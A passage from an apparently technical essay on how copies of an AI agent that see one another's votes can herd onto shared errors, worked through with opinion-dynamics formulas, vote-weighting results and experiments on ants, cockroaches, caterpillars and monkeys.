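The figure of 3.2 voices measures how much the vote fluctuates. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, define effective group size by accuracy instead, as the number of independent voters whose majority would be right as often as the group's. By that measure, the 25 copies count as less than one voter, because their majority is right 66% of the time and a single copy is right 70% of the time.

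Some studies apply the formula to agreement on answers, whether right or wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured agreement among copies of a small Qwen model at about 0.97 on difficult multiple-choice questions before the copies saw one another's answers. At that level, 30 copies count as about one independent copy. On open-ended arithmetic problems, reading one another's answers raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.78. Copies that are always right also always agree, so high agreement is not a fault in itself.

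### Why a shared cue wins in a large group

*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) had worked out the same example for animals. Each member of a group smells the water to judge which of two patches holds food, and the group follows the majority. Each member is right with probability r + ε when the current is favourable, which happens with probability g, and with probability r − ε when it is not. Here r is the reliability of the smell, not a correlation. Setting r = 0.65, ε = 0.25 and g = 0.6 gives the 90% and 40% questions above. Very large groups approach perfect accuracy only if members are right more than half the time even when the current is unfavourable. Otherwise the groups' accuracy is g, which is 60% here.

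A second model in the same paper shows that shared information can decide a group's choice even when only a minority relies on it. Some members use a private cue, which each samples independently, and the rest use a cue that is the same for everyone. If the private cue is right 70% of the time and 30% of a large group uses the shared one, then 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the group has correct private information, just short of a majority. The group is therefore right only when the shared cue is right. When private cues are 70% accurate, the shared cue decides the outcome once more than about 29% of the group relies on it.

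For copies of an AI agent, the shared cue could be something the model learned in training or a document that every copy has read. An engineer might give each copy a different document to make their errors more independent. But if those documents lead to the right answer 70% of the time and 30% of the copies ignore them and answer from training, the same arithmetic shows that the result of a large vote still depends on whether the answer from training is right.

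Small groups do better than large ones in these cases because enough members may happen to get correct private information to outvote the shared error. Kao and Couzin (2019) found that dividing a large group into subgroups can have a similar effect. In the 60–40 example, if 25 copies vote in five committees of five and the committees then vote, accuracy rises from 66.2% to about 67.5%, which is still worse than one copy alone. For independent voters who are right 70% of the time, the same arrangement lowers accuracy from 98% to 97%, because each committee discards its minority's votes.

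### Bias and copying together

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, add the shared bias h to the copying curve:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The bias h is on the same scale as the group opinion m. An agent with h = 0.2 behaves as if the group were 0.2 further towards A than it is, so it is equally likely to pick A or B when the others favour B by 60 to 40. If β = 2, it picks A with probability ½[1 + tanh(0.4)], or 69%, when the others are evenly split.

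A group that keeps revising its choices comes to rest where the agents' average answer equals the opinion they see, which is where

m = tanh(β(m + h))

For β = 2 and h = 0.2, this has three solutions, two of them stable. At the first stable solution, m = 0.98, about 99% of the group supports A. At the second, m = −0.87, about 94% supports B, even though each agent would tend to reject B at an even split. The third solution, m = −0.43, marks the threshold between them. If more than about 72% of the group starts on B, the group tends to stay there; otherwise it tends to move to A. So a hundred copies that start 75–25 for B would settle at about 94–6, while the same copies starting 65–35 for B would end up almost unanimous for A.

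How strong must the bias be to rule out the B resting point? Imagine a plot of the agents' average answer, tanh(β(m + h)), against m. The group rests where this curve crosses the diagonal, and the resting point is stable if the curve is flatter than the diagonal there. As h increases, the curve shifts towards A, and the two crossings on the B side move closer together until they merge. At that moment the curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope is 1. The slope at a crossing is β(1 − m²). Setting this equal to 1 gives m = −s, where

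s = √(1 − 1/β)

Putting m = −s into the resting condition gives −s = tanh(β(h − s)). Undoing the tanh and solving for h gives the boundary:

h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

If β is above 1, the group can get stuck on the side it is biased against when the bias is smaller than h_c, but it always returns to its preferred side when the bias is larger. For β = 2, s is 0.71 and h_c is 0.27, so a bias of 0.2 is too weak to guarantee a return. The last column below gives the boundary as a quantity an experimenter can measure directly.

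| Majority force β | Boundary h_c | Chance of picking A at an even split, for a bias at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

Strong majority-following can therefore override a strong preference. With β = 3, a group can stay on B even though each member would pick A nine times out of ten if the others were evenly split. De Marzo and colleagues report that, in their simulations with nine language models, the boundary separated the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

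A finite group stays stuck for a long time but not forever, because eventually enough agents will pick A by chance to carry the group over the watershed. For β = 2 and h = 0.2, a standard estimate of the waiting time is on the order of 100 rounds of revision for 50 agents, 1,000 for 100 agents and tens of thousands for 200. A group of 50 might therefore recover within a long experiment, but a group of 200 probably would not.

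Group size matters even more in Deneubourg's formula. Multiplying the A term by 2.2 gives its agents the same preference for A, so they pick it 69% of the time at an even split. With the ants' values of k = 20 and n = 2, a group of 100 then always returns to A, because k keeps copying too weak to overcome the bias. Only groups of more than about 155 can get stuck on B. Without the preference, groups of more than 40 can get stuck on either option. Between 40 and 155, copying can amplify a lead but cannot keep the group on B against a bias this strong.

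It may be hard to predict h from the answers copies give alone. De Marzo and colleagues estimate it from answers that agents give while looking at a list of others' opinions. Rewording the prompt changed both β and h, sometimes enough that a pair of opinions could cross the boundary. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, h tended to shrink as the list grew, while β stayed about the same or increased. This conflicts with the 2024 finding by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia that the majority force weakens as groups grow, perhaps because the studies used different models. If the newer pattern holds, large groups are easier to trap than small ones under this curve as well.

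### Almost equal options

The equal-options control becomes less clear when the options are only nearly equal. Suppose β = 2 and agents pick A 52% of the time at an even split, a bias of h = 0.02. A group that starts evenly divided will amplify whichever lead appears first. In a group of 50, chance fluctuations are larger than the bias, so only about 61% of runs end on A. In a group of 1,000, the fluctuations are smaller and about 90% of runs end on A. Much larger groups would end on A almost every time.

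Comparing the very large groups with the blind baseline would show that the copies influence one another, because a 52% preference can't produce a majority of about 98% without copying. Without that comparison, an experimenter who ran only those groups might conclude that there was no influence, since every run would end on the same side. Another check is to start some groups with a large majority for B. If the copies ignore one another, the group will return to 52% for A from any start, but if they copy as described here, a group that starts well beyond an even split in favour of B will stay on B.

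### What copying does to errors

Suppose β = 2 and the copies face one of the misleading questions, where each is right 40% of the time when the group is evenly split. Their shared bias towards the wrong answer is then about 0.1. If they start evenly divided and keep revising, most large groups will settle with about 99% of copies choosing the wrong answer. Copying has preserved the error and made it look much more certain than the 60–40 preference behind it. A majority vote without contact between the copies would usually be wrong too, but the split would show that they were unsure.

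Copying usually helps on a question that each copy gets right 69% of the time when the visible votes are evenly split. The group tends to settle at 99% for the right answer, so far fewer copies are wrong than if each had answered alone. But an unlucky start can leave more of them wrong. Suppose the first copies answer without seeing any votes and are also right 69% of the time. If only four answers go onto the list this way, there is about a 9% chance that at least three are wrong, which is enough to put the list beyond the watershed. If ten go on first, the chance that at least eight are wrong is only about 0.2%.

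Animals can also spread a chance error this way. Jeanson and colleagues describe forest tent caterpillars that strongly prefer a nutritionally balanced food when tested alone. In groups, the caterpillars follow one another's silk so closely that they get trapped at whichever food they find first.

A lucky start can also correct a shared error. On the misleading question, the watershed above which copying tends to favor the right answer is at about 60% right answers. If each of the first ten blind answers has a 0.4 probability of being right, at least seven will be right about 5% of the time, and copying then tends to keep the group on the right answer. With a hundred blind answers, the share of right answers almost never passes the watershed. Collecting more blind answers before the copies see one another protects them against bad luck on questions the model usually gets right, but makes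 the group more certain to err on questions it usually gets wrong.

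## Theory of unequal weights: when weighting individuals can stop a herd

An engineer who wants some copies to count for more than others can change three things. The first is the copies' attention weights, which set how much each copy listens to each of the others. For example, all of them could be told to listen mainly to a reviewer. The second is their reliance on others, meaning how much weight a copy gives the group's choices relative to its own reading of the question. The third is the vote weights that a program applies when it adds up the answers, which leaves the copies themselves unchanged. Lower reliance can stop a small lead from growing, but unequal attention generally can't, and vote weights apply only after the copies have chosen.

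### Unequal attention leaves the threshold where it was

Suppose that every copy has one unit of attention to divide among the group, as in the model by Sueur, Deneubourg and Petit. Let w_ij be the share that copy i gives to copy j. The shares are never negative, and each copy's shares add up to 1. If m_j is copy j's average opinion, from −1 (always B) to +1 (always A), then copy i's next answer is on average

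m_i = tanh(β Σ_j w_ij m_j)

Near an even split, tanh(x) is close to x, so each copy responds with about β times the weighted average opinion it sees. If every copy leans towards A by the same small amount m, that average is m however unequal the weights are, so each copy responds with about βm. The lead therefore grows only if β is above 1, just as with equal weights.

No other pattern of opinions can grow faster, because a weighted average is never larger than the largest number in it. No copy's lean can therefore exceed β times the largest lean in the previous round. In matrix terms, the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights is 1, so the weights alone cannot keep enlarging a pattern of opinions. The even split therefore becomes unstable at β = 1 whether the copies attend to everyone equally or mostly to a reviewer. With β = 2, the equation also has a solution for any weights in which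 every copy picks the same option 98% of the time.

A theorem from control engineering gives the same threshold. *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity* (Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard, 2020) models agents whose opinions vary in strength. Each opinion fades at a rate d, while other agents' opinions influence it through an S-shaped function multiplied by an attention level u. If agents do not reinforce their own opinions, the neutral state becomes unstable at u = d/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. When d and λ are both 1, the threshold is 1, as above.

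The theorem assumes that all agents have the same d and u and that none has a bias or outside information. It also requires λ to be real and separate from the other eigenvalues. To predict which pattern emerges, it further assumes that λ occurs only once, which excludes groups made of unconnected blocks.

The threshold of 1 also depends on agents averaging the opinions they see. If they add them up instead, λ is N − 1 when everyone sees everyone and 2 when each agent sees two neighbours in a ring. A ring of 25 would then need 12 times as much attention to start herding as a fully connected group of 25. Copies that respond to the raw counts on a tally may be closer to adding than to averaging.

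### What a dominant agent changes

The argument so far treats opinions as averages, but each vote is either A or B, which matters when much of the attention goes to one agent. Suppose that 25 copies, including the reviewer, all give half their attention to the reviewer's vote and divide the other half equally among the remaining 24. With β = 2 and a reviewer who votes A, about 98% of the others settle on A too. On about 2% of its turns, the reviewer votes B by chance. Everyone then sees a nearly even split, so the whole group may well follow it to B. On a rough estimate, this group changes sides once every hundred rounds. A group of 25 with equal attention would do so only once in tens of thousands of rounds, because one stray vote hardly changes what its members see. The dominant agent makes the herd's choice less durable, but the group is no less unanimous at any given moment.

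Concentrated attention can produce something like a herd below the threshold. With β = 0.8, copies that attend to everyone equally stay near an even split. If they give half their attention to the reviewer, about 78% agree with it once they have had time to respond, although the reviewer changes its own vote every few turns.

An agent's influence on the outcome is the total attention it receives, with each share multiplied by the influence of the agent that gives it. These influences add up to 1 and form the left eigenvector of the table of weights. In the example, the reviewer has an influence of 0.5 and each of the others about 0.02. Bizyaeva and colleagues show that, close to the threshold, the group goes to the side with the larger total bias, weighted by each agent's influence. If the reviewer leans slightly towards A, all 24 others must lean equally strongly towards B to cancel it.

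The same numbers give the effective number of voices. If agents start with independent opinions, the influence-weighted average of those opinions is as steady as an equal average of

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

opinions, where s₁, s₂ and so on are the influences. For the 25 copies this is 1 / (0.25 + 0.0104), or about 3.8. With a thousand copies and the same dominant reviewer, it would still be just under 4.

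*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) examines when such influence ruins a crowd's judgement. In its model, each agent starts with an independent estimate that is right on average, then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of its neighbours' estimates. Averaging leaves a lean that everyone shares unchanged. When the estimates in a connected group converge, they converge on the average of the starting estimates, weighted by each agent's influence. Golub and Jackson prove that this consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence shrinks to zero.

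An agent's influence can be hard to see from the weights alone. In one of their examples, every follower gives a small share of its attention to a leader and keeps the rest for its own opinion. If that share is 1%, and the leader also gives away 1% of its attention, the leader has half of all the influence, however many followers there are. In another example, agents form a chain in which each gives 90% of its attention to the agent before it and 10% to the one after, and the first gives 90% to itself. The first agent has about 89% of the influence, even though only one other agent listens to it directly. A pipeline in which each copy mainly reads the previous copy's work has much the same structure.

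How fast a group agrees doesn't show whether it is right. Golub and Jackson note that agents agree at once whether they weight everyone equally, and do well, or all follow one member, and may do badly. Agreement is slow when the group splits into parts that pay little attention to each other. Accuracy requires weaker conditions in this repeated-averaging model than when agents choose one after another. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) finds that naive agents who choose in sequence give early agents too much influence, and that the density of connections then matters even where it makes no difference to repeated averaging.

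Agents that start out identical can acquire unequal influence. In *Emergence of Leadership within a Homogeneous Group*, Eskridge, Valle and Schlupp (2015) simulated groups of 10 to 150 using a rule for anonymous following previously fitted to capuchin monkeys. They gave every individual the same initial tendency to lead, which rose slightly when others followed its attempt to move off and fell when the attempt failed. Individuals with a high tendency started more moves and were slower to follow. In every run, the group separated into leaders and followers, and attempts that the whole group joined were more common than under the original rule. Copies of an AI agent that carry a record of past successes in their context might separate in a similar way, and this simulation gives no reason to expect that the separation would reduce herding.

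### Relying less on others

Suppose instead that a share f of the copies can't see any votes and, having no bias, divides evenly between A and B. The rest copy as before. The group opinion then settles where

m = (1 − f) tanh(βm)

The slope at an even split is now (1 − f)β, so herding ends once f is above

1 − 1/β

This is a third of the group for β = 1.5, half for β = 2 and two thirds for β = 3. Even a smaller share makes the overall majority less lopsided, as these figures for β = 2 show.

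| Share of copies that ignore the others | Leading option's share among those that copy | Leading option's share in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 97% | 92% |
| 25% | 93% | 82% |
| 40% | 83% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The formula also predicts when herding ends in a quite different model, from *Phase transition in the majority rule model with the nonconformist agents* (Muslim, Wella and Nugraha, 2023). Four randomly chosen agents meet at a time and all adopt the majority's opinion, or keep their own if there is a tie. Near an even split, this turns a group opinion of m into 1.5m on average within the four, so the formula predicts that herding ends when agents act independently on more than a third of occasions. The paper calculates the same threshold directly. On a square grid, where agents meet only their neighbours, independence on about 6% of occasions is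 enough, so the formula can greatly overstate the independence needed when agents see only a local part of the group.

Lowering every copy's reliance on the group opinion has the same threshold. If each copy multiplies the group opinion it sees by a factor w before responding, the slope is wβ, and herding ends when w is below 1/β. Hiding the votes from half the copies is probably easier in practice than finding an instruction that halves w for all of them, because an instruction's effect has to be measured.

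Telling a copy to trust its own previous answer is different, because that answer may itself have come from copying. The instruction makes the group slower to change, even when it should.

Deneubourg's constant k also protects against herding by lowering each agent's reliance on the real votes, because it adds imaginary votes to the count. This protection weakens as the group grows, but hiding the votes from a fixed share of the copies works at any group size.

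More independent voters may be needed when votes accumulate and nobody changes an earlier choice. *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2011) considers independent voters who are right with probability q and herders who always vote with the current majority. If every herder votes for the wrong option, the right one still receives a share fq of the votes, where f is the share of independents. A wrong majority can last only if fq is below one half. To rule it out, independents must make up at least 1/(2q) of the voters, which is 56% when they are right 90% of the time and 71% when they are right 70% of the time. Even if independents are always right, the paper's formula gives a wrong majority in one run out of eight when 60% of the voters are herders.

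These herders follow any majority, however narrow. Hisakado and Mori contrast them with voters who copy in proportion to the votes and who only slow the vote's convergence on the option the independents prefer. *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* (2011) provides some evidence that the share of herders matters among people, too. Changing that share altered how the vote converged, and the model that describes the experiment has a critical share beyond which most voters may end up wrong.

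Independence is much less useful on questions the model tends to get wrong. If independent copies are right only 40% of the time, then by the same arithmetic a correct majority can't last once more than five sixths of the voters are independent. With fewer independent voters, a lucky start could at least lead the herders to the right answer.

### Separate blocks and negative weights

Attention weights can also divide a group into blocks. If copies attend only to members of their own block, each block has the same threshold of β = 1 and herds separately. Four large blocks with no bias would all settle on the same option in only one run out of eight, so the group as a whole usually keeps some variety.

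Two blocks can stay opposed even when the separation between them is only partial. Suppose there are two equal blocks and β = 2, and one block has settled on A and the other on B. Each block acts on the other like a bias towards its own option. They can stay opposed as long as every copy gives less than about 19% of its attention to the other block. Above that, both blocks end up on the same option.

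A block still adds little more than a single agent would, however many copies it has. Bizyaeva and colleagues prove that members of a block converge on one opinion if they have the same parameters and their connections meet certain conditions, so a model can treat the block as one agent. A shared bias also reduces the variety between blocks. With the 52% preference for A from the earlier example, twenty blocks of 50 would end with about twelve on A and eight on B, whereas a single group of 1,000 would usually put nearly everyone on A. With a much stronger preference, all twenty blocks would choose A, and separating them would achieve nothing.

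Weights can also be negative, so that a copy moves away from what another copy chooses. For example, the members of two equal teams might give positive weight to their own team and negative weight to the other, with the sizes of the weights adding up to 1. Swapping the names of the options for one team turns every negative weight into a positive one, so the earlier argument applies and the threshold is again β = 1. Above that threshold, one team settles on A and the other on B, so the overall count is 50–50 even though the copies are not choosing independently.

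Which camps form depends on who opposes whom. In simulations from *Patterns of Nonlinear Opinion Formation on Networks* (Bizyaeva, Matthews and colleagues, 2020), a hub that opposed all its neighbours ended up alone on its side. When every copy gives equal negative weight to every other copy, the group stays close to an even split if the copies revise one at a time. If they all revise at once and β is above 1, they overcorrect and swing between A and B from round to round.

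Contrarians who act only against unanimity are less effective at stopping a herd than agents who ignore everyone. Muslim and colleagues also simulated groups of four that sometimes switched together to the opposite opinion when they all agreed. Herding ended only when they switched on two thirds of such occasions, whereas a rate of one third was enough when agents acted independently.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

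Vote weights leave the copies' behaviour unchanged and affect only how a program combines their answers. For two equally likely options and independent voters of known accuracy, Nitzan and Paroush found the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). A voter who is right with probability p should get a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. This is 2.20 for a voter who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 for 70%, 0.41 for 60% and 0 for 50%. One 90% voter therefore outweighs two 70% voters who disagree with it, but not three. The logarithm appears because the odds of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add.

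Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption here. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *The significance of independent decisions in uncertain dichotomous choice situations*, prove that if some voters copy others before voting, no weighting of the votes can make the group do better than it would by voting independently under the best rule. Any rule for counting the copied votes is also a rule for counting the voters' original views, and the best rule for those views must do at least as well. The best rule gives no weight to voters who only follow others.

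The proof assumes that interaction leaves each voter's skill unchanged, so it doesn't cover copies that pass on useful evidence or reasons. It also assumes that the group can use the best voting rule. Suppose three voters are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time but must decide by simple majority. The group is right 87% of the time if they vote independently and 90% if the two weaker voters copy the strongest. Copying helps here because it gives the strongest voter's judgment more weight, as the best voting rule would. It doesn't help three equally skilled voters. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, copying one of them lowers the group's accuracy from 78% to 70%.

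### Why copies give little to weight on

Copies with the same instructions and information have the same accuracy, so the log-odds rule gives them all the same weight and reduces to a simple majority. An engineer who doesn't know this may mistake chance differences in test scores for differences in accuracy. Suppose that 25 copies, each right 70% of the time with independent errors, take a test of 20 questions. The best will typically get about 18 right and the worst about 10. The log-odds rule would then give the best a weight of 2.20 and the worst a weight of 0, and the 25 votes would be worth only about 18 equal ones. Berend and Kontorovich point out that a perfect score produces an infinite weight. For small samples, they analyse a more cautious rule that sets each weight to the measured accuracy minus one half. This rule avoids infinite weights but can't take full advantage of a single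 excellent voter.

Shared errors are a more serious problem because, when a question misleads all the copies, weighting them unequally can't make the correct answer the more likely one. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an extreme example with dependent signals, where the probability that the better candidate wins equals the probability that a single voter's signal is right, regardless of how many people vote or how the rule weights them. Golub and Jackson's result has the same limit. If all the starting estimates are wrong in the same direction, spreading influence evenly only makes the group converge more reliably on the shared error.

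Weighting becomes useful when the copies hold different information. Suppose five copies each read a different strong document and are right 90% of the time, while 20 others each read a different weak one and are right 60% of the time. If all their errors are independent, a simple majority of the 25 is right about 96% of the time, and log-odds weights raise this to over 99%.

But the weights have to account for which copies read the same document. If the five strong copies all read one document and give the same answer, the log-odds rule still assigns them a combined weight of 11, which the 20 others can't outvote even if they are unanimous. The group is then right only as often as that document, 90% of the time. Dividing the weight of a single 90% voter among the five raises this to 92%. In this case, giving all 25 copies an equal vote also raises it to 92%.

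## Animal experiments: anonymous copying and copying of known individuals

Biologists have offered the same choice to dozens of fresh groups of insects, tested group members alone, and added a better option after a group had settled. Insects mostly copy anonymously. The evidence on copying known individuals comes mainly from monkeys and lemurs that set off in groups. These animals decide whether to join, which isn't quite the same as choosing between two options.

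### Equal options and group size

Jeanson and colleagues show the U-shaped pattern of outcomes between identical options in six experiments of 15 to 49 trials each. The animals in these experiments copy one another in very different ways. Honeybees attacking two identical lures concentrate on one, because each sting releases an alarm odour that attracts more attackers. Young German cockroaches gather under one of two identical shelters, as in the simulation described earlier. Migrating spiders follow the silk of earlier spiders.

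The bees sometimes attacked both lures, partly because some trials had few attacks in total. A group below its tipping size would also split between two options. But the bees themselves determined how often they attacked, so the colonies that attacked less may have differed in other ways too.

The values fitted to Argentine ants on the bridge, k = 20 and n = 2, don't hold for every set-up. Perna and colleagues mention an experiment with ants in a corridor where the best-fitting exponent n was 4. If k were still 20, the tipping size would be about 13 instead of 40.

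Cockroaches provide a clearer test of group size. In feeding experiments that Jeanson and colleagues describe, groups of 50 German cockroaches divided evenly between two identical food sources, while in groups of 200 most fed at one. If Deneubourg's formula applied, the tipping size would be between 50 and 200. Yet groups of only 20 cockroaches of the same species settle under a single shelter. The mechanism seems to be the same, since cockroaches stay longer in company whether they are feeding or resting, but the strength of the effect must differ. So the tipping size depends on the task as well as the animal, and experimenters need to measure it separately for each task.

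Two group sizes are also too few to test the formula itself. They show that larger groups converge more, but Lanan and colleagues got the same result by simulating ants that could not notice small differences in scent.

Group size should matter less when ants respond to a proportion of their colony, as a comparison of two other species shows. Small colonies of pharaoh ants can't maintain a trail because too few ants walk it to replace the pheromone that evaporates, as the model with evaporation predicts. The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* uses a quorum instead. Its workers commit to a new nest once enough nestmates are there, and the number they require depends on the size of the colony, so colonies of fewer than 50 ants and colonies of more than 400 can both reach a decision. A rule based on a proportion has no fixed tipping size, and neither does Deneubourg's formula when k = 0.

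### Getting stuck on the worse option

*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) reported the experiment mentioned earlier, in which ants kept to a long branch after a shorter one opened. Beckers and colleagues similarly found in 1990 that once a colony of black garden ants (*Lasius niger*) had established a trail to a poor food source, it failed to switch to a richer one that appeared later.

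According to Jeanson and colleagues, these ants adjust how much trail they lay to the quality of the food, which is enough for a colony to select the richer of two sources without any ant comparing them. If the better source appears second, the trail to the first is already strong, and every ant that follows it renews it, so the colony keeps using the poorer source for longer than the pheromone would last by itself.

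Copying may not be the only reason a colony fails to switch food sources. Black garden ants quickly learn where food is from what they see on the way, and an ant that remembers the old source may return there whatever the trail smells like. Jeanson and colleagues note that such memories can strengthen a trail or override it. Some ants in the colony could therefore be repeating their own earlier choices. The same problem would arise with AI agents that can see a record of their earlier choices.

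Not all ant species get stuck on the first path they establish. The big-headed ant *Pheidole megacephala* uses a long-lasting pheromone when exploring and a short-lived one when recruiting nestmates to food. When experimenters gave its colonies a long path first and a short one later, most of the ants switched to the short one.

Evidence of a harmful herd is stronger when the animals choose well alone, as forest tent caterpillars (*Malacosoma disstria*) do. In experiments reported in *When the group denies individual nutritional wisdom* (2007), a bridge had the balanced food that single caterpillars prefer at one end and an unbalanced food at the other. Colonies chose between the two at random, going to whichever the first caterpillar found, and then stayed there for at least 24 hours.

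This comes close to the test proposed earlier for AI agents, in which the early lead goes to an option that agents tend not to choose when alone. The caterpillars tested singly provide the no-copying baseline, and their choices rule out a shared preference for the bad food. The random outcomes also suggest that colonies settle on one option almost immediately. In Deneubourg's formula, that would mean a k close to zero, because a single caterpillar's path is enough to determine the colony's choice.

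*Plasticity of collective behavior in a nomadic early spring folivore* (Despland, 2013) explains why the error lasts. Each caterpillar marks its silk with a long-lasting pheromone, and marks just as much when hungry as when fed. The trail therefore shows how many caterpillars have passed but not what they found. Even when a few left the trail and found the better food, the rest of the colony stayed where it was.

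Despland retells an observation by the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre, whose pine processionary caterpillars formed a closed circle on the rim of a flower pot. They walked round it every day for about a week with food nearby. On the eighth day, one got stuck behind a caterpillar that had stopped moving and went down the outside of the pot, and the ones behind it followed.

Whether forest tent caterpillars get trapped on a poor food depends on its protein content. *Collective choice of a higher-protein food source by gregarious caterpillars* reports that groups stayed on a poor food containing protein but left an equally poor food that was low in protein. Caterpillars that lack protein explore more and follow trails less closely, so choosing the low-protein food weakens the copying that keeps the group there. AI agents that see only one another's votes have no such correction, but they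 might if they could also see how their choices had turned out.

The caterpillars also have a reason to follow each other that copies of an AI agent lack when voting on a factual question, where agreement has no value of its own. Young caterpillars die if isolated, even in good laboratory conditions. In the field, groups that huddle in the sun can warm themselves well above the air temperature, which a single caterpillar can't do. Staying together may be worth a day on poor food, so a choice that looks wrong in a feeding test may still benefit the animal.

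### A group can reverse a preference without getting trapped

Laurent Salazar, Nicolis and colleagues (2017), in *Group choices seemingly at odds with individual preferences*, found a different way for groups to depart from their members' preferences. They gave American cockroaches two shelters, one scented with vanillin, which attracts many insects. Fourteen males tested one at a time entered the scented shelter more often and stayed there slightly longer, 13 seconds on average against 11 in the unscented one. In 13 groups of 16 males, the unscented shelter held more cockroaches, 5.7 on average against 2.8 in the scented one.

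Most groups would have chosen the scented shelter if they had amplified their members' preference, and the averages for the two shelters should have been about equal if they had ignored the smell. Laurent Salazar and colleagues propose that vanillin makes the shelter more attractive but the cockroaches less attractive to one another. In their simulations, nearly all groups chose the scented shelter when attraction between cockroaches was equally strong in both shelters. When attraction was weaker in the scented shelter, more than half chose the unscented one, as in the experiment.

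They did not measure that attraction directly, and they mention that the smell of food with no food present might instead make the animals more aggressive. Either way, an experimenter who measured the preference of cockroaches tested alone, then added the same strength of copying for both shelters, would have predicted the wrong shelter. The models discussed so far assume that a vote for A attracts as strongly as a vote for B. This may also be untrue for AI agents. For example, they might follow a majority more readily towards a cautious answer than towards a risky one.

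### What a single ant does

The fits of k and n come from whole colonies, so they don't show how an individual ant responds to scent. To find out, Perna and colleagues put twelve groups of 1,000 Argentine ants, one group at a time, into an empty arena one metre across and filmed each group for an hour. Pheromone is invisible, so they estimated the scent at each point from the number of ants that had already walked over it.

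In the proportional response described at the start, an ant's average turn reached about 35 degrees when all the scent was on one side. Doubling the scent on both sides did not change the response, although ants seemed not to detect very faint trails. The turns varied randomly, with a standard deviation that was also roughly 35 degrees.

A simplified calculation shows how random error can make the choice of branch disproportionate. If 60% of the scent is on the left, the difference between the two sides divided by the total is 0.2, so the ant turns 7 degrees to the left on average. With a random error of 35 degrees, it ends up left of its old direction 58% of the time, slightly less than the 60% expected from proportional copying. Ants that chose like this would never settle on one branch.

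If the ant turns several times before reaching the fork, its drift to the left grows in proportion to the number of turns. The random errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of that number. The ant is on the left 61% of the time after two turns and 69% after six. Deneubourg's formula with n = 2 and k = 0 also gives a 69% chance of going left.

| Share of scent on the left | One noisy turn | Six noisy turns | Deneubourg's formula, n = 2, k = 0 |
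|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 69% | 69% |
| 70% | 66% | 84% | 84% |
| 80% | 73% | 93% | 94% |
| 90% | 79% | 97% | 99% |

An experimenter would need several hundred choices at an exact 90–10 split to tell the last two columns apart. Nobody gets that many on a real bridge, because every ant that crosses changes the scent. Perna and colleagues derive a curve of this kind and conclude that it would fit the bridge experiments as well as Deneubourg's formula does.

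A second ambiguity remains even when the model fits group outcomes well, because a change in k can offset a change in n. The tipping size is 40 when k = 20 and n = 2, but also when k = 10 and n = 1.5, or k = 60 and n = 4. Results from colonies near that size would hardly distinguish these pairs.

If n were a fixed property of the ant's senses, a longer approach to the fork would not change the choice curve. If the steepness comes from repeated noisy turns, a longer approach makes the curve steeper and noisier turns make it flatter. This may partly explain why the corridor and the bridge gave different exponents, although the experiments probably differed in other ways too.

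Perna and colleagues measured the turning rule in an open arena, where the ants had no food to fetch and seldom met a wall. When they gave simulated ants the same rule on a forked bridge, about 70% of them ended up on one branch, whereas real colonies are nearly unanimous. A settled share of 70% needs a slope only just above 1. Perna and colleagues caution that the result depends on the size of the bridge and the amount of noise, and that they had no data on how ants behave along walls. The simulation therefore shows that a proportional response can produce a choice of branch, but not that it explains the choice real colonies make.

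For a long time, there was little direct evidence of how single ants respond to a given concentration of pheromone. *Pheromone communication in ants*, which examines three species at different concentrations, notes that the models nevertheless explain colony behavior well.

For AI agents, it is therefore better to measure the copying curve on single agents, under the conditions the group will work in. A steepness inferred from how one group converged may not apply when agents read the votes more often or in a different form.

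### Joining those one knows

Monkeys and lemurs know the members of their group, so their copying can depend on who has already moved. Sueur and colleagues used the division of attention described earlier to simulate a group setting off. Ten individuals are resting when one of them leaves. Each second, every individual still resting may join, with a probability that rises in proportion to the attention it gives to those already moving. The run ends when nobody has joined for 300 seconds.

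The central individual always divides its attention equally among the other nine. The share of attention each of the others gives it ranges from one ninth in the equal network to all of it in the star network. Sueur and colleagues ran each of six such networks 10,000 times. The table leaves out the equal network, where it makes no difference who starts.

| Attention that others give the central individual | Number moving, central individual starts | Number moving, another starts | Wait for first follower, central individual starts | Wait for first follower, another starts |
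|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (star) | 9.99 | 5.1 | 7 s | 137 s |
| 75% | 9.99 | 8.89 | 7 s | 99 s |
| 50% | 9.99 | 9.79 | 12 s | 76 s |
| 25% | about 10 | about 10 | 23 s | 57 s |
| 12.5% | about 10 | about 10 | 41 s | 54 s |

Unequal attention greatly affected speed but had little effect on how many individuals finally moved. Even when the others gave three quarters of their attention to one individual, nearly nine out of ten left when somebody else started. Only the star network was very different, and its average of 5.1 is misleading because the group rarely splits in half. The joining probabilities imply that in nearly half of those runs nobody follows before time runs out. In most of the others, the central individual joins and almost everyone follows it.

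We can't use the model to determine whether unequal attention prevents convergence in general, because animals in it never turn back after leaving. The number of animals on the move can only grow, and only the 300-second limit can stop that growth.

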